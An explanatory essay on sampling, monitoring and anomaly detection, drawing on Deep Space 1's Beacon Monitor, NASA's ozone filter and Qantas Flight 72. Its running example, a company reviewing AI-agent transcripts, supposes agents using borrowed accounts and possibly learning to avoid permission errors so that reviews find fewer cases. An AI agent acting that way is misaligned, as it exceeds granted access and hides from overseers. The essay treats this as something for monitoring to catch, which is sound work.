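The trigger also has to fire quickly. With 10 megabytes of memory per machine, a delay of half a second reduced the share of complete traces to 58%. With 100 megabytes, over 90% survived a three-second delay, but fewer than 20% survived 6.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the default of one gigabyte allows about a minute, so the data would be gone before a customer noticed a strange login the next morning.

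The company could keep the fleet's transcripts for much longer than it does now. A year of them would take up about 1.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If privacy rules and customers' contracts allow it, the company could keep every run for a year and use triggers and samples only to choose which runs people read.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

Suppose the reviewers can read 100 transcripts a day. In stratified sampling, they divide the runs into groups, called strata, and take a random sample from each. For example, 200 of the day's 10,000 runs might contain a permission error, including eight of the ten that used a borrowed account. If the reviewers read 50 runs from that group and 50 from the other 9,800, they will find at least one borrowed account on about nine days in ten, compared with about one day in ten for a simple random sample of 100.

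The sample is now deliberately unrepresentative. About 2% of the transcripts read will show a borrowed account, 20 times the true rate. To correct for this, the reviewers weight each run by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Runs with a permission error had a one-in-four chance, so each counts as 4, and each of the others counts as 196. A failing run with selection probability *p* adds 1/*p* to the estimated total when it is selected and nothing when it isn't, so on average it adds exactly 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means its average over many samples is the true total of ten.

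On any single day, the estimate can be far off. The reviewers will typically find two borrowed accounts in the first group and estimate a total of eight. On about one day in 100, they will also find one in the second group, which raises the estimate by 196.

The best split depends on the purpose. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the reviewers would use Neyman allocation, a standard formula that would draw about 78 of the 100 transcripts from the large group, where the uncertainty is greatest. For the best chance of finding an example, they should read all 100 from the group with permission errors. But then the other runs would have no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct for that. If agents later learned to avoid permission errors, the reviewers would find fewer cases even though the problem continued.

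Weighting also requires recording the selection probabilities. Dapper's adaptive version stored the probability with each trace. This is harder with tail sampling because several rules may apply to one trace. If the rules are to keep all errors and 1% of everything, an error trace should have a weight of 1 even if the 1% rule also selected it. OpenTelemetry has an optional feature that calculates the combined probability and records it with each trace it keeps.

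### Requests that were never sent

Weighting cannot make up for an event that never happened because the measuring software was waiting. Gil Tene, co-founder of the software company Azul Systems, named this problem coordinated omission. It often affects load testers, which are programs that send artificial requests to a server to measure how quickly it responds.

*How NOT to Measure Latency* (Tene, 2015) describes a server that should receive 100 requests a second. The server answers each request in one millisecond for the first 100 seconds, then stalls completely for 100 seconds. The load tester waits for each answer before sending the next request, so it records 10,000 responses of one millisecond and a single response of 100 seconds, an average of about 11 milliseconds.

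Real users would have kept sending requests during the stall. About 10,000 would have arrived, with waits ranging from almost zero to 100 seconds and averaging 50. The true average over all requests is therefore about 25 seconds, more than 2,000 times the measured figure. The 99.99th percentile is nearly 100 seconds, but the load tester reports one millisecond.

This can lead engineers to choose the worse server. Suppose a second server slows down to five milliseconds for the last 100 seconds but never stalls. Tene points out that its measured 99.99th percentile is five milliseconds, so it looks worse than the server that stalled. In this case the averages would rank the two correctly, at three milliseconds for the second server and 11 for the first, because the single very long response raises the first server's mean.

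Waiting also makes the test easier for the server. In the conference talk *Good Performance for Bad Days* (2025), AWS engineer Marc Brooker notes that this kind of test reduces the load when responses slow down. Real traffic keeps arriving and forms a queue, which the server has to work through after the stall. He says many benchmarks still have this flaw. The problem also affects published research. Friedrich's *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking* discusses it in connection with a load generator used in nearly every new study of NoSQL databases.

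The remedy is to send requests on a fixed schedule and measure each response time from when the request was due. This isn't always the right test, because some clients wait for an answer before sending another request, as an agent in the fleet does when it runs a command. But customers keep submitting tasks during a stall, so a test of the whole service should keep sending them.

Tene finds the same error in monitoring code. Suppose a program checks a server every second but waits for each reply before sending the next check. A stall of 100 seconds then leaves one slow check in the log instead of 100. If the company keeps a random 1% of checks, it has only a 1% chance of keeping that slow check, compared with a 63% chance of keeping at least one if the log had all 100.

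### Wide events or pre-computed metrics?

Engineers disagree about whether to store events at all. Supporters of wide events, including Honeycomb, would store them and calculate statistics when a question comes up. A wide event is one record per request or run, with many fields such as the customer, software version, account, duration and result. The alternative is to choose the metrics in advance, update them as events occur, and discard the events.

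Metrics take far less storage than raw events when the operators of a busy service have only a few fixed questions. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a second and each request produces a one-kilobyte event. Storing every event would take 864 gigabytes a day. Counting requests by 20 types, five possible results and 50 servers would instead require 5,000 counters. Saving all of them once a minute at 16 bytes each would take about 115 megabytes a day, even if traffic doubled.

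But the number of counters multiplies with every new field. If the engineers also want to separate 100,000 customers, there are 500 million possible combinations. Saving that many counters every minute would take 11.5 terabytes a day, over 13 times as much as storing the events. An event store only has to add the customer's ID to each record. Metrics are therefore a poor choice for questions about individual customers, accounts or runs, which are often the ones that matter after an incident.

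Sampling reduces the cost of storing events, but it loses the main advantage of a counter, which registers every occurrence of a known failure. Searching the events also costs money. At Google in 2010, a single index for finding Dapper traces took up almost three-quarters as much space as the traces themselves, and one team complained that it couldn't search its own notes in the traces quickly.

OpenTelemetry recommends sampling for many large systems, but advises against it for teams that only look at aggregates, since they can calculate those in advance. It also notes that sampling has drawbacks, including the time engineers spend maintaining the rules and the risk of losing critical information, so buying more storage may be cheaper.

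A service can also keep both counters and a sample of events, as long as it updates the counters before it discards anything. The counters then cover every event, and the sample provides examples to investigate. The fleet doesn't need to discard events, though. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling in systems that produce tens of small traces a second or fewer, and the fleet produces about one run every nine seconds, although its runs are large. When the company discovers its first borrowed account, it can add a counter for runs that use two accounts. That counter won't include earlier runs, but if the company has kept the transcripts, it can search them to find out how often this happened before.

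## What happened when a spacecraft summarised its own health?

The company in the running example can keep every transcript because disks are cheap. A distant spacecraft has a slow radio link and shares a few large antennas with other missions, so its software may have to select what to send before any engineer has seen the data. NASA tested one way of doing this on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to try out 12 new technologies. In the Beacon Monitor experiment, the spacecraft assessed its own health, sent one of four radio tones to show how urgently it needed contact, and prepared summaries for engineers to download.

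### Why send a tone instead of telemetry?

Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* that engineers usually downloaded data from a deep-space probe daily or several times a week and spent a lot of time analysing it. Most of the time, the data showed that everything was normal. Each download also occupied the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide system of large antennas, which could not have supported all the missions NASA was planning. A smaller antenna can pick up a tone, usually within 15 minutes.

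DeCoste, Finley and colleagues give the fullest account of the experiment in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, part of the *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission. They estimated what tones would save in the two-year extended mission that was to follow the tests. Without tones, the mission would need 48 hours of antenna time every four weeks. Replacing some longer sessions with half-hour tone checks might reduce that to 18 hours and save $18,248. This was only a projection, because the team didn't rely on tones during the main mission.

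Tones could also reduce risk. Deep Space 1 had an ion engine, which pushes very gently for months, and the spacecraft would miss its target asteroid if the engine stayed off for more than a few weeks. With weekly telemetry sessions, a shutdown just after a session could go unnoticed for almost a week. A tone between sessions would reveal it within days.

### Four tones and silence

| Signal | Meaning | Example |
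|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything works, so there is no need to download telemetry | |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened; make contact when convenient | A device has reset itself to clear a radiation error |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft may deteriorate or lose data | Memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | The spacecraft has an emergency it can't fix; make contact immediately | The engine's steering mechanism is stuck |
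| No tone | The beacon system is off, the antenna isn't pointing at Earth, or a fault prevents transmission | |

JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* suggests a month and a week as possible deadlines for the two middle tones. Engineers could change which events produced which tone. For example, Sherwood and colleagues say that a device reset might be urgent early in a mission, when nobody expects it, and interesting later.

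Each of the four tones had its own frequency. The ground software searched for all four, picked the strongest, and reported it only if it exceeded a threshold. Otherwise it reported "no signal", which could also happen because of problems on the ground. During the tests, wind stopped the receiving antenna several times, and once the spacecraft began transmitting before it had risen above the station's horizon. For optical navigation, the spacecraft turned to photograph asteroids and work out its position. These turns changed the temperature of the oscillator that set the tone's frequency, and the frequency could then drift too fast for the detector to follow a weak signal. DeCoste and colleagues recommended waiting about four hours after an optical navigation session before sending a tone.

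A single missed tone is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Sherwood and colleagues point out that a healthy spacecraft might skip a tone to do something more important, so engineers need to know the history of tones and the time since the last one. For example, suppose there is a one in 5,000 chance that a fault has silenced the spacecraft, and the ground misses 5% of tones from a healthy one, the most the experiment's targets allowed. If the misses are independent, the chance of such a fault is about 0.4% after one silent check, 7% after two in a row, and 62% after three.

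This reasoning works only if a healthy spacecraft normally sends a tone. The team behind SIRTF, a planned infrared space telescope, considered a cheaper scheme with a single tone that meant "help". The telescope would normally be observing, but if it detected a problem, it would turn towards Earth and transmit a plain radio signal. Ground controllers would listen every two hours, in addition to regular contact every 12 hours, so they could learn of a problem within two hours instead of 12. The scheme would require no changes to the telescope's existing design.

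Both accounts mention the drawback that silence could mean either that the telescope was fine or that it had failed and couldn't transmit. Even many silent checks in a row would not be evidence of failure, because a healthy telescope would be silent too. The scheme still seems worthwhile as an addition to regular contact. It would speed up the response to faults that left the telescope able to call for help, and the 12-hour contacts would reveal the rest as before. The scheme would become dangerous if the team treated silence as proof of health and cut back on those contacts.

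### What the spacecraft put in its summaries

If a tone called for contact, engineers would download a summary of everything since the last session. The aim was to fit all the relevant data into one session of four to eight hours. The spacecraft sent it in this order:

1. A top-level summary listed events since the last contact.
2. Episodes gave detailed data from around the time when a sensor went outside its limits. They covered that sensor and others that might be causally related.
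3. Snapshots recorded every channel at long intervals, such as every 15 minutes. (A channel is one stream of measurements, such as a battery's temperature.)
4. Performance data covered manoeuvres and other events that engineers had asked about in advance.

Sending the top-level summary and episodes first presumably meant that an interrupted session would lose only less important data. For each channel that went outside its limits, the software also calculated statistics such as the minimum, maximum and mean, and how fast values were changing.

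Suppose a battery's temperature exceeds its limit for three minutes. A snapshot every 15 minutes has a one in five chance of catching this, but the violation starts an episode. The software then collects data from during and after the violation, as well as one-minute summaries from before it, so engineers can see what led up to it. This resembles Hindsight's retroactive sampling, but the spacecraft keeps the earlier data as summaries instead of full records.

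The limits could vary with what the spacecraft was doing, because a temperature that is normal during a manoeuvre might be alarming during quiet cruising. Someone had to supply limits for each activity, but when the Beacon team asked the spacecraft's engineers for them, the team generally received one set with instructions to apply it to everything. Limits wide enough for the most extreme activity can hide a problem during the others.

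The first episodes also lacked detail. Each contained only ten samples, two minutes apart, because the team feared that one sensor with repeated violations would fill the telemetry buffer. They planned to change this to 20 samples, six seconds apart, and to cap the number of episodes per channel. The new episodes would show finer detail but cover less than two minutes instead of 18. The cap would limit how much of the buffer a noisy sensor could fill, but it could also leave engineers without an episode if the same sensor later detected a real fault.

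A channel that came close to its limit without crossing it would leave even less evidence. The spacecraft's separate fault-protection software kept the minimum and maximum values of the sensors it monitored, but the summary software tracked minimums and maximums only after a violation. DeCoste and colleagues recommended that future summary systems track these values all the time.

### Wrong units, negative numbers and false alarms

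Before launch, engineers had tested the Beacon software only to check that it didn't interfere with other programs. It needed a new version before it could run, and the team first turned on the summaries on February 19, 1999. They had set each limit just outside the range of values seen since launch, yet several channels soon went outside their limits. The team had written many limits in engineering units, such as degrees, while the spacecraft stored much of the data as uncalibrated sensor counts. They turned the summaries off after a few hours.

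With corrected limits, fewer channels raised alarms on March 8, but some sensors reported negative values even though their readings could only range from 0 to 255. The flight software had wrongly treated these eight-bit numbers as if they had a plus or minus sign. It stored values from 0 to 127 correctly but subtracted 256 from anything higher, so 200 became −56.

If both limits were 128 or higher, the team could subtract 256 from them too. But no pair of limits would work for a sensor with a normal range of, say, 100 to 150. Normal readings would appear either between 100 and 127 or between −128 and −106, and all abnormal readings would fall between those two ranges. A normal reading of 140 would appear as −116 and set off an alarm. A new version of the Beacon software, which started running on June 15, worked around the error.

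Even with correct numbers, the limits needed regular changes. Temperatures fell as the spacecraft moved away from the Sun, and optical navigation moved power and temperature sensors outside their usual ranges. The engineers confirmed that this was expected. The team solved this by counting the whole period of turning and settling as a manoeuvre, with its own limits, instead of only the time the thrusters fired.

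Some alarms came from events that engineers on the ground had never seen. The Beacon software could read sensors once a second, much more often than the spacecraft sent readings to Earth, so it caught brief excursions that fell between the readings on the ground. The fault-protection software had recorded the extreme values of the same sensors, which confirmed that the excursions were real. DeCoste and colleagues list these alarms as false, and the excursions may well have been harmless, but the measurements were correct. The engineers had formed a mistaken idea of normal behaviour from sparser data. The onboard summary therefore contained information that was missing from the less processed telemetry on the ground.

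### Limits that the software learned

The team also tested limits that came from training data instead of an engineer's judgement. ELMER (Envelope Learning and Monitoring using Error Relaxation) was an early example of anomaly detection by machine learning. A statistical network learned a sensor's expected range from normal data. This range could change over time and depend on other sensors. The team trained the network on the ground with data from the mission's first four months and uploaded the resulting functions.

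Over 81 days, ELMER's limits followed a solar panel's gradual temperature drift so closely that the fixed limits would have been off the chart's scale. Tight limits like these can reveal a small departure from the trend long before a fixed limit would.

Ground tests gave the best evidence that ELMER could detect unforeseen events. During a manoeuvre, the solar panels turned away from their usual angle and a heater unexpectedly switched on. ELMER detected this although nobody had described the scenario to it. A heater switching on can be normal or abnormal depending on the other sensor readings, and ELMER had learned how several measurements normally vary together.

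The results in flight were much less conclusive. Because of limited memory, ELMER monitored only ten sensors on board, all for temperature, while the conventional limits covered 76 channels. It recorded three violations during the primary mission. The spacecraft's turns during optical navigation explained two of them, so the team classed those as false alarms. The third was still unexplained when DeCoste and colleagues wrote their report. At most one alarm was therefore a real anomaly, and we cannot tell from the flight data how many anomalies ELMER would catch or miss.

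The experiment also left open whether engineers could run a mission from summaries. The team wanted summaries to be sufficient to choose a corrective action at least 75% of the time. DeCoste and colleagues consider the technology fully validated, but they don't report how often the summaries were sufficient. Nobody relied on the summaries to determine the spacecraft's condition during the primary mission. The flight team couldn't easily open them, because the main tools for viewing them were on the Beacon team's workstation.

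### Should summaries and fault protection use the same rules?

Fault protection software detects failures on board and puts the spacecraft into a safe standby mode if it can't correct them. In the original design, its monitors would also have triggered the tones, but JPL separated fault protection from the Beacon software when it redesigned the flight software about 18 months before launch. Standby mode still corresponded to the urgent tone, while the Beacon software chose among the other tones by checking sensors against its own limits.

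The separation gave the Beacon team more freedom to choose sensors, but their rules were cruder than those of fault protection, which could combine many measurements before identifying what had failed. DeCoste and colleagues therefore warn that the two systems should use the same detection methods, because otherwise the summaries may not contain the relevant data.

For example, fault protection might flag a heater as broken because it is switched on but its temperature isn't rising. If the temperature is still within its limits, the summary software doesn't start an episode. Engineers would learn that the spacecraft had entered standby mode, but they would have only a snapshot every 15 minutes to work out why.

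If summaries use all the same rules as fault protection, they will probably miss any failure that fault protection misses, a disadvantage the warning doesn't address. The two systems' separate records were also useful on Deep Space 1, where one confirmed the brief excursions the other had reported. It seems safer to start an episode whenever either system detects something, and to keep a few statistics for every channel in case neither does.

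### From Deep Space 1 to New Horizons

Deep Space 1 kept sending tones almost every week until May 2000, with the summaries switched on throughout. *The Deep Space 1 Extended Mission* (Rayman and Varghese, 2001) includes Beacon among the technologies that had some role after the primary mission. But the Deep Space Network had no system for providing antennas on demand, so if a tone indicated that contact was needed, somebody had to request a session manually.

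On November 11, 1999, the spacecraft's star tracker failed. The tracker recognised patterns of stars to determine which way the spacecraft was pointing, and without it the spacecraft went into a safe mode. According to Rayman and Varghese, engineers needed a large volume of telemetry to understand the failure in context, but the slow link and infrequent antenna sessions severely hampered them. An urgent tone works well for alerting engineers to such a failure, but it doesn't give them the data they need to diagnose it.

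NASA had planned to use beacon technology on missions to Europa, Pluto and the Sun. New Horizons, which launched in 2006 and flew past Pluto in 2015, uses status tones while it hibernates, when much of the spacecraft is switched off to reduce wear and operating costs. Lakdawalla (2007) describes its first hibernation, when the Deep Space Network checked twice a week for a "green" tone, meaning that all was well, or a "red" one, meaning that the spacecraft needed help. By late 2014, it had spent 1,873 days in hibernation, about two-thirds of its flight time, according to SwRI, the lead scientist's research institute.

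In *No Sleeping Back on Earth!*, Stern (2017) says the spacecraft can send seven tones, one green and the others shades of red. He recalls only "a handful" of red tones in about 250 weeks of hibernation on the way to Pluto.

On June 23, 2026, New Horizons woke from a 321-day hibernation, its longest so far. NASA (2026) reports that every weekly tone had been green and that the spacecraft was in good health. If "a handful" means five, the earlier rate of red tones was about 2% a week. At that rate, the chance of 46 green weeks in a row is about 40%, so the record is encouraging but doesn't show that the spacecraft has become more reliable. Its good health on waking is better evidence of whether the tones were accurate, because it is a check that doesn't depend on them.

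Hibernation suits this kind of monitoring because few things need a quick response. The spacecraft isn't using its engine to reach a target, and its instruments store their data until it wakes. With a weekly tone, the team can still be unaware of a problem for seven days, plus the nearly nine hours that the signal now takes to reach Earth. Deep Space 1 could spare only a few weeks without thrust, so losing one would have used up a large part of that margin.

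### Is a tone just a small amount of telemetry?

DeCoste and colleagues see a tone as a command from the spacecraft to the ground about how soon to make contact. They insist that engineers should not think of it as a little bit of telemetry, because anyone who does can easily argue that a little more would be better.

A tone is telemetry in the ordinary sense. Four tones can convey at most two bits, so many different faults have to share a tone. But the claim makes sense as design advice, because if the ground has four possible responses, four tones are enough to choose between them, provided that the spacecraft has judged its condition correctly. Sending more data can also require a stronger signal. When Deep Space 1's star tracker failed, the network's 34-metre antennas could still send it commands but could not receive its telemetry. Tones are designed for signals too weak for telemetry.

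The ground can't check the spacecraft's judgement from the tone. If the limits are too wide, a failing spacecraft sends "nominal". The tests didn't fully examine this judgement either. The team never enabled the onboard software that would have sent an urgent tone when the spacecraft entered standby mode, and the spacecraft sent urgent tones only on command. In the three April 1999 tests where the tone came from the onboard Beacon software, the ground received "interesting" each time.

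Engineers also learned things from the signals that the signals weren't designed to convey. During one test, the tones didn't change at exactly the predicted times, which led the team to discover an error of 18 to 19 seconds in how they converted the spacecraft's clock readings. After the star tracker failed, the team didn't know which way the spacecraft was facing, so they used a radio signal that carried no message to help point the main antenna at Earth. In January 2000, they made the spacecraft rotate once every 45 minutes while the Deep Space Network measured the strength of its signal. The signal was strongest when the antenna swept past Earth, so they could predict the next pass and send a command to stop the rotation.

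## What goes wrong when a filter decides which readings are believable?

Deep Space 1's software raised alarms by comparing readings with limits, and wrong limits caused several false alarms. A plausibility filter uses limits or similar rules to decide which readings later software should use at all. Most systems need one because sensors and data links produce errors, but its designer has to guess what those errors will look like. A NASA filter in the 1980s marked genuine measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole as suspect. In 2008, a filter on an Airbus let false readings through, and the aircraft dived.

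### Did NASA's software delete the ozone hole?

In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported ground measurements showing a large fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried an ozone-mapping instrument, TOMS, since 1978, so people wondered why NASA hadn't reported the hole first.

The popular explanation is that the computer discarded the evidence. The Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* says that scientists instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they went back to the full record. RealClimate (2017) calls a similar version "mostly true, but not quite".

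Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, rejected the story in a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. He wrote that the software flagged any value under 180 Dobson units (DU), equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick, as possibly wrong, rather than simply discarding it. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission errors spoiled some of them. The threshold was reasonable at the time because nobody had reliably reported ozone that low before 1983.

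The team noticed the hole because of those flags. Data processing ran about nine months late, so the readings from October 1983 didn't go through the software until the middle of 1984. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the month as June, while the letter gives July. The number of flags then jumped. The team first suspected the instrument, because the satellite was well past its one-year design life, but they soon ruled out a fault.

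They then compared the satellite's readings with those from the South Pole station, which reported about 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180. *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument*, a report on data quality, found that the two agreed well in most years, so the team had good reason to trust the station. But its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. A plausibility filter would not have caught this mistake, because 300 DU was a normal value.

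Halley Bay's measurements would have supported the satellite readings, but they didn't go to the international archive that NASA used. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 DU. His letter went to a centre that didn't manage the satellite instruments, and Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that anyone there contacted their team. The team hadn't yet processed that spring's data anyway.

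In October 1984, new measurements from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's low values. The team submitted a conference abstract in December, five months before the British paper appeared, and showed the first satellite map of the hole in August 1985. Bhartia and McPeters were part of this team, so they have an interest in defending it. But the published abstract names October 1983 and 1984, and a 1986 paper withdrew the station's faulty readings. If their account is right, the flags delayed the discovery very little, while the false station readings delayed it by about four months and the slow processing by about nine.

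### Why NASA could recompute the low values

Removing the flags wasn't enough to produce an accurate map. TOMS measured ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back, and the software estimated ozone from this using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles had totals of 200 to 650 DU, so the software couldn't reliably process an atmosphere with a total of 150 DU. Past experience therefore limited what the system could report through both the profiles and the filter's threshold.

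The team created new profiles by extending the trend between the profiles for 250 and 200 DU. For example, if a layer of air held 40 DU of ozone in the 250 DU profile and 30 DU in the 200 DU profile, it would hold 20 DU in a new profile for 150 DU. The new profiles had the wrong shape at some heights, but later maps with better profiles showed that the errors in the totals were not large. The team could use the new profiles only because they had kept the measurements behind the flagged values.

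### How false readings got through on Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three flight-data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to spikes in the angle-of-attack data. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and in cruise it is normally 2–3°. If it gets too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight control computers push the nose down.

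Three sensors each supplied one unit, and the computers checked all three values 25 times a second:

1. Normally, they used the average of values 1 and 2, and limited how fast the result could change.
2. If value 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of the three, they kept using the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any value stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, without a message to the crew.
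4. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average of values 1 and 2, with no limit on how far it could jump. They then returned to step 1.

Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft and could both be wrong in the same way, so the computers didn't simply use the median. On a test flight in December 1991, both were wrong in the same way, and an earlier design rejected the one correct sensor. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold in the redesign that followed. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during fast manoeuvres, so the computers had to take a new value when the hold ended.

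A single short spike does no harm under these rules, because it is over before the computers take a new value. Airbus knew that spikes could occur on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. Its engineers didn't foresee that a second spike might be present 1.2 seconds after the first began, when step 4 would accept it as genuine.

On Flight 72, sensor 1's value was 50.6° and sensor 2's was 2.3°, so their average was about 26°. The computers ordered a sharp nose-down movement. The limit in step 1 then prolonged the error by slowing the return from 26° to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the control stick had no effect.

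Averaging also made the false reading look more believable. Another check in the computers switched off part of the automatic nose-down response if the angle was above 30°. A value of 50.6° would have failed this check, but the average of 26° passed. With sensor 2 at 2.3°, a spike above about 58° would have raised the average past 30° and caused a gentler dive.

The aircraft pitched to 8.4° nose-down and lost 690 feet, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. According to the ATSB, the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. Airbus has since redesigned the software, and the ATSB considers the new version safe from false data from any single unit.

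### What could the flight recorders show?

The unit sent the angle of attack 16 times a second, but the flight data recorder stored it only once a second. The recorder caught dozens of spikes, including one immediately before each dive, but its data couldn't show how long each spike lasted or how many were missed. Those details were essential because the accident depended on the spikes' timing. If two spikes each last 0.4 seconds and start 1.2 seconds apart, a once-a-second recorder has only a 20% chance of catching both and a 40% chance of missing both.

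Airbus therefore had to infer the spike from the aircraft's movements. In simulations, a false angle of 26° for about 0.4 seconds reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down. The spike must also have lasted less than a second, because otherwise the computers would have rejected the unit and logged a fault.

When unit 1 marked a reading as invalid, the recorder usually stored another unit's reading instead, so its record of measurements such as pitch and roll looked almost clean. A second recorder, which the airline used for routine monitoring, mostly didn't substitute readings and showed frequent spikes in the same measurements. By comparing the two records, the ATSB could infer that unit 1 had marked most of the spikes as invalid but had sent the false angles of attack as valid.

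The second recorder had a different flaw. It stored any angle above 45° about 45° too low, so a 50.6° spike appeared as 5.8°. The normal range for the whole flight is 1–10°, so an investigator with only this recorder could have mistaken 5.8° for a real reading.

The number 50.625° was also a clue to the fault. The unit sent each value as a string of binary digits with a label for the type of measurement. An altitude of 37,000 feet is 32,768 + 4,096 + 136 feet. In an angle-of-attack message, the digits for 32,768 and 4,096 feet would stand for 45° and 5.625°, which add up to 50.625°. The recorder didn't store the smaller digits that make up the other 136 feet. The unit had probably sent its altitude with the wrong label. Not every angle spike fits this explanation, but 88% of the spikes in Mach number, a measure of speed, exactly matched the altitude at the time.

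The unit's own tests checked whether values were within a permitted range, but they didn't catch this because they ran before the step where the labels went wrong. Even if they had run later, they would have missed most of the spikes, which were within that range.

### Would the aircraft have been safer without the filter?

Both filters depended on an expectation about errors. NASA's treated very low ozone readings as likely errors, and Airbus's relied on a spike being over by the time the computers took a new value. When such an expectation is wrong, a filter can reject a correct but unexpected reading or accept an unfamiliar kind of error. This doesn't mean that engineers should remove the filter.

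On Flight 72, the filter stopped almost all the spikes. Without any filtering, the aircraft might have dived at many of them instead of twice. The same unit had failed in the same way in September 2006, when the crew received false stall warnings for 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. Flight 72 was the only case the ATSB knew of, in over 28 million flight hours, in which false angles from one unit had made an A330 or A340 dive.

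The cockpit warnings suggest how unfiltered errors affect people. In the two minutes before the first dive, the crew heard at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. Most were spurious, so a genuine warning would have been hard to pick out.

Unfiltered errors would also have damaged the ozone maps. If one TOMS measurement in 10,000 were bad, a year's data would contain 5,000 false values, some of which could look like small ozone holes.

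### Should a filter delete, replace or flag?

| Action | What later software receives | What an investigator can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | A gap, or a shorter list | At most, the number of missing readings |
| Replace | A believable number | Nothing, unless another record has the original |
| Flag | The original reading with a warning | The original reading and the reason for doubt |

Suppose half the ozone readings over a region are 250 DU and half are 150, so the true average is 200. If the software deletes everything below 180, the average becomes 250. If it replaces each low reading with the last one it accepted, the average is still 250, but no readings appear to be missing. If it keeps the low readings and flags them, a scientist can calculate both averages and see that half the data are in doubt.

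Flagging therefore seems the best default for records. Its main weakness is that analysts often leave out flagged data, which affects the results in the same way as deletion if nobody looks at the flags. Unflagged data can also mislead, as when Flight 72's faulty unit marked its spikes as valid.

Flight control software needs a number 25 times a second, so it can't wait for a scientist to judge a flagged reading. Replacing the reading is reasonable there, as long as the recorder stores the original beside the substitute. Flight 72's main recorder stored −45° for any angle of attack from sensor 1 that the unit marked as invalid, so those originals were lost. It kept the spikes because the unit had sent them as valid. If the recorder had substituted another unit's angles whenever the computers rejected a reading, the spikes would have disappeared from its record.

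### Why count the rejected readings?

A filter's rejection rate can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the accepted data. TOMS made about 137,000 measurements a day. If errors normally caused 14 flags a day, chance would change that number by only about four. If ozone then fell from 300 to 150 DU in 1% of the measurements and the filter flagged them all, the daily count would rise by about 1,370, roughly a hundredfold. With the rest of the world averaging 300 DU, the global average would fall by only 1.5 DU if the low readings were included, and wouldn't change at all if they were left out.

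It helps to record where and why readings failed as well as how many did. Random transmission errors should be scattered across the map, while a real change in the atmosphere will probably be concentrated in one region. Kleespies, in *discovering the ozone hole*, recalls that his job on NASA's ozone team in 1978 included mapping where the software for an earlier satellite had failed. The software distinguished about eight types of failure, including ozone below a limit of roughly 200 DU.

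A count might also have helped on Flight 72. The ten stall warnings suggest at least ten angle-of-attack spikes in under two minutes, far more than Airbus expected on an entire flight. Each spike was too short for the one-second rule, and the computers had no rule for repeated short ones. A rule that rejected a unit after, say, five spikes in a minute would probably have rejected the faulty one before the first dive. But it could also reject a healthy unit in unusual conditions and leave the aircraft with only two.

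The company with the fleet of AI agents could do the same. Suppose its software excludes runs longer than an hour from the daily statistics because they are usually crashes, and this normally removes 20 runs a day. If the number rises to 60 after an update, chance is very unlikely to be the reason, since it would typically change the count by only four or five. The average score of the remaining runs might not change. But the count can't reveal false readings that look normal, such as the South Pole station's 300 DU. Someone can find those only by comparing them with another source.

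## How do engineers look for an anomaly that nobody has described?

A rule written for known errors won't reliably catch a fault that nobody has thought of. But engineers can describe normal behaviour, usually by training software on past data, and then look at whatever departs from it most. ELMER did this for ten temperature sensors on Deep Space 1. What such software finds depends on how its designers measure a departure from normal.

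### Several ways to measure "unusual"

Suppose the company with the fleet of AI agents records the number of tool calls and the duration of every run, and converts both to standard deviations above or below their means. The simplest measure of how unusual a run is would be its distance from the average run. A run at (3, 3) made many calls and took a long time, and its distance is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. A run at (1, −1) made more calls than usual but finished sooner, and its distance is only about 1.4. Nearest-neighbour methods instead use the distance to the most similar past runs, so they could flag the second run if healthy runs never combine more calls with a shorter duration. Both methods can detect a fault only if it changes something the company measures, so they could miss a run with a borrowed account, which may have an ordinary duration and number of calls.

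An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error is Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where xᵢ is an input number and x′ᵢ is its rebuilt version.

Healthy runs with more calls take more time, so suppose the two numbers are normally almost equal. A tiny autoencoder could then store only their average and return it twice. It compresses (3, 3) to 3 and rebuilds (3, 3), so the error is zero. It compresses (1, −1) to 0 and rebuilds (0, 0), so the error is 1² + (−1)² = 2. Ranking the two runs by distance gives the opposite order. An autoencoder can therefore catch an odd combination of ordinary values but miss an extreme run that fits the usual pattern.

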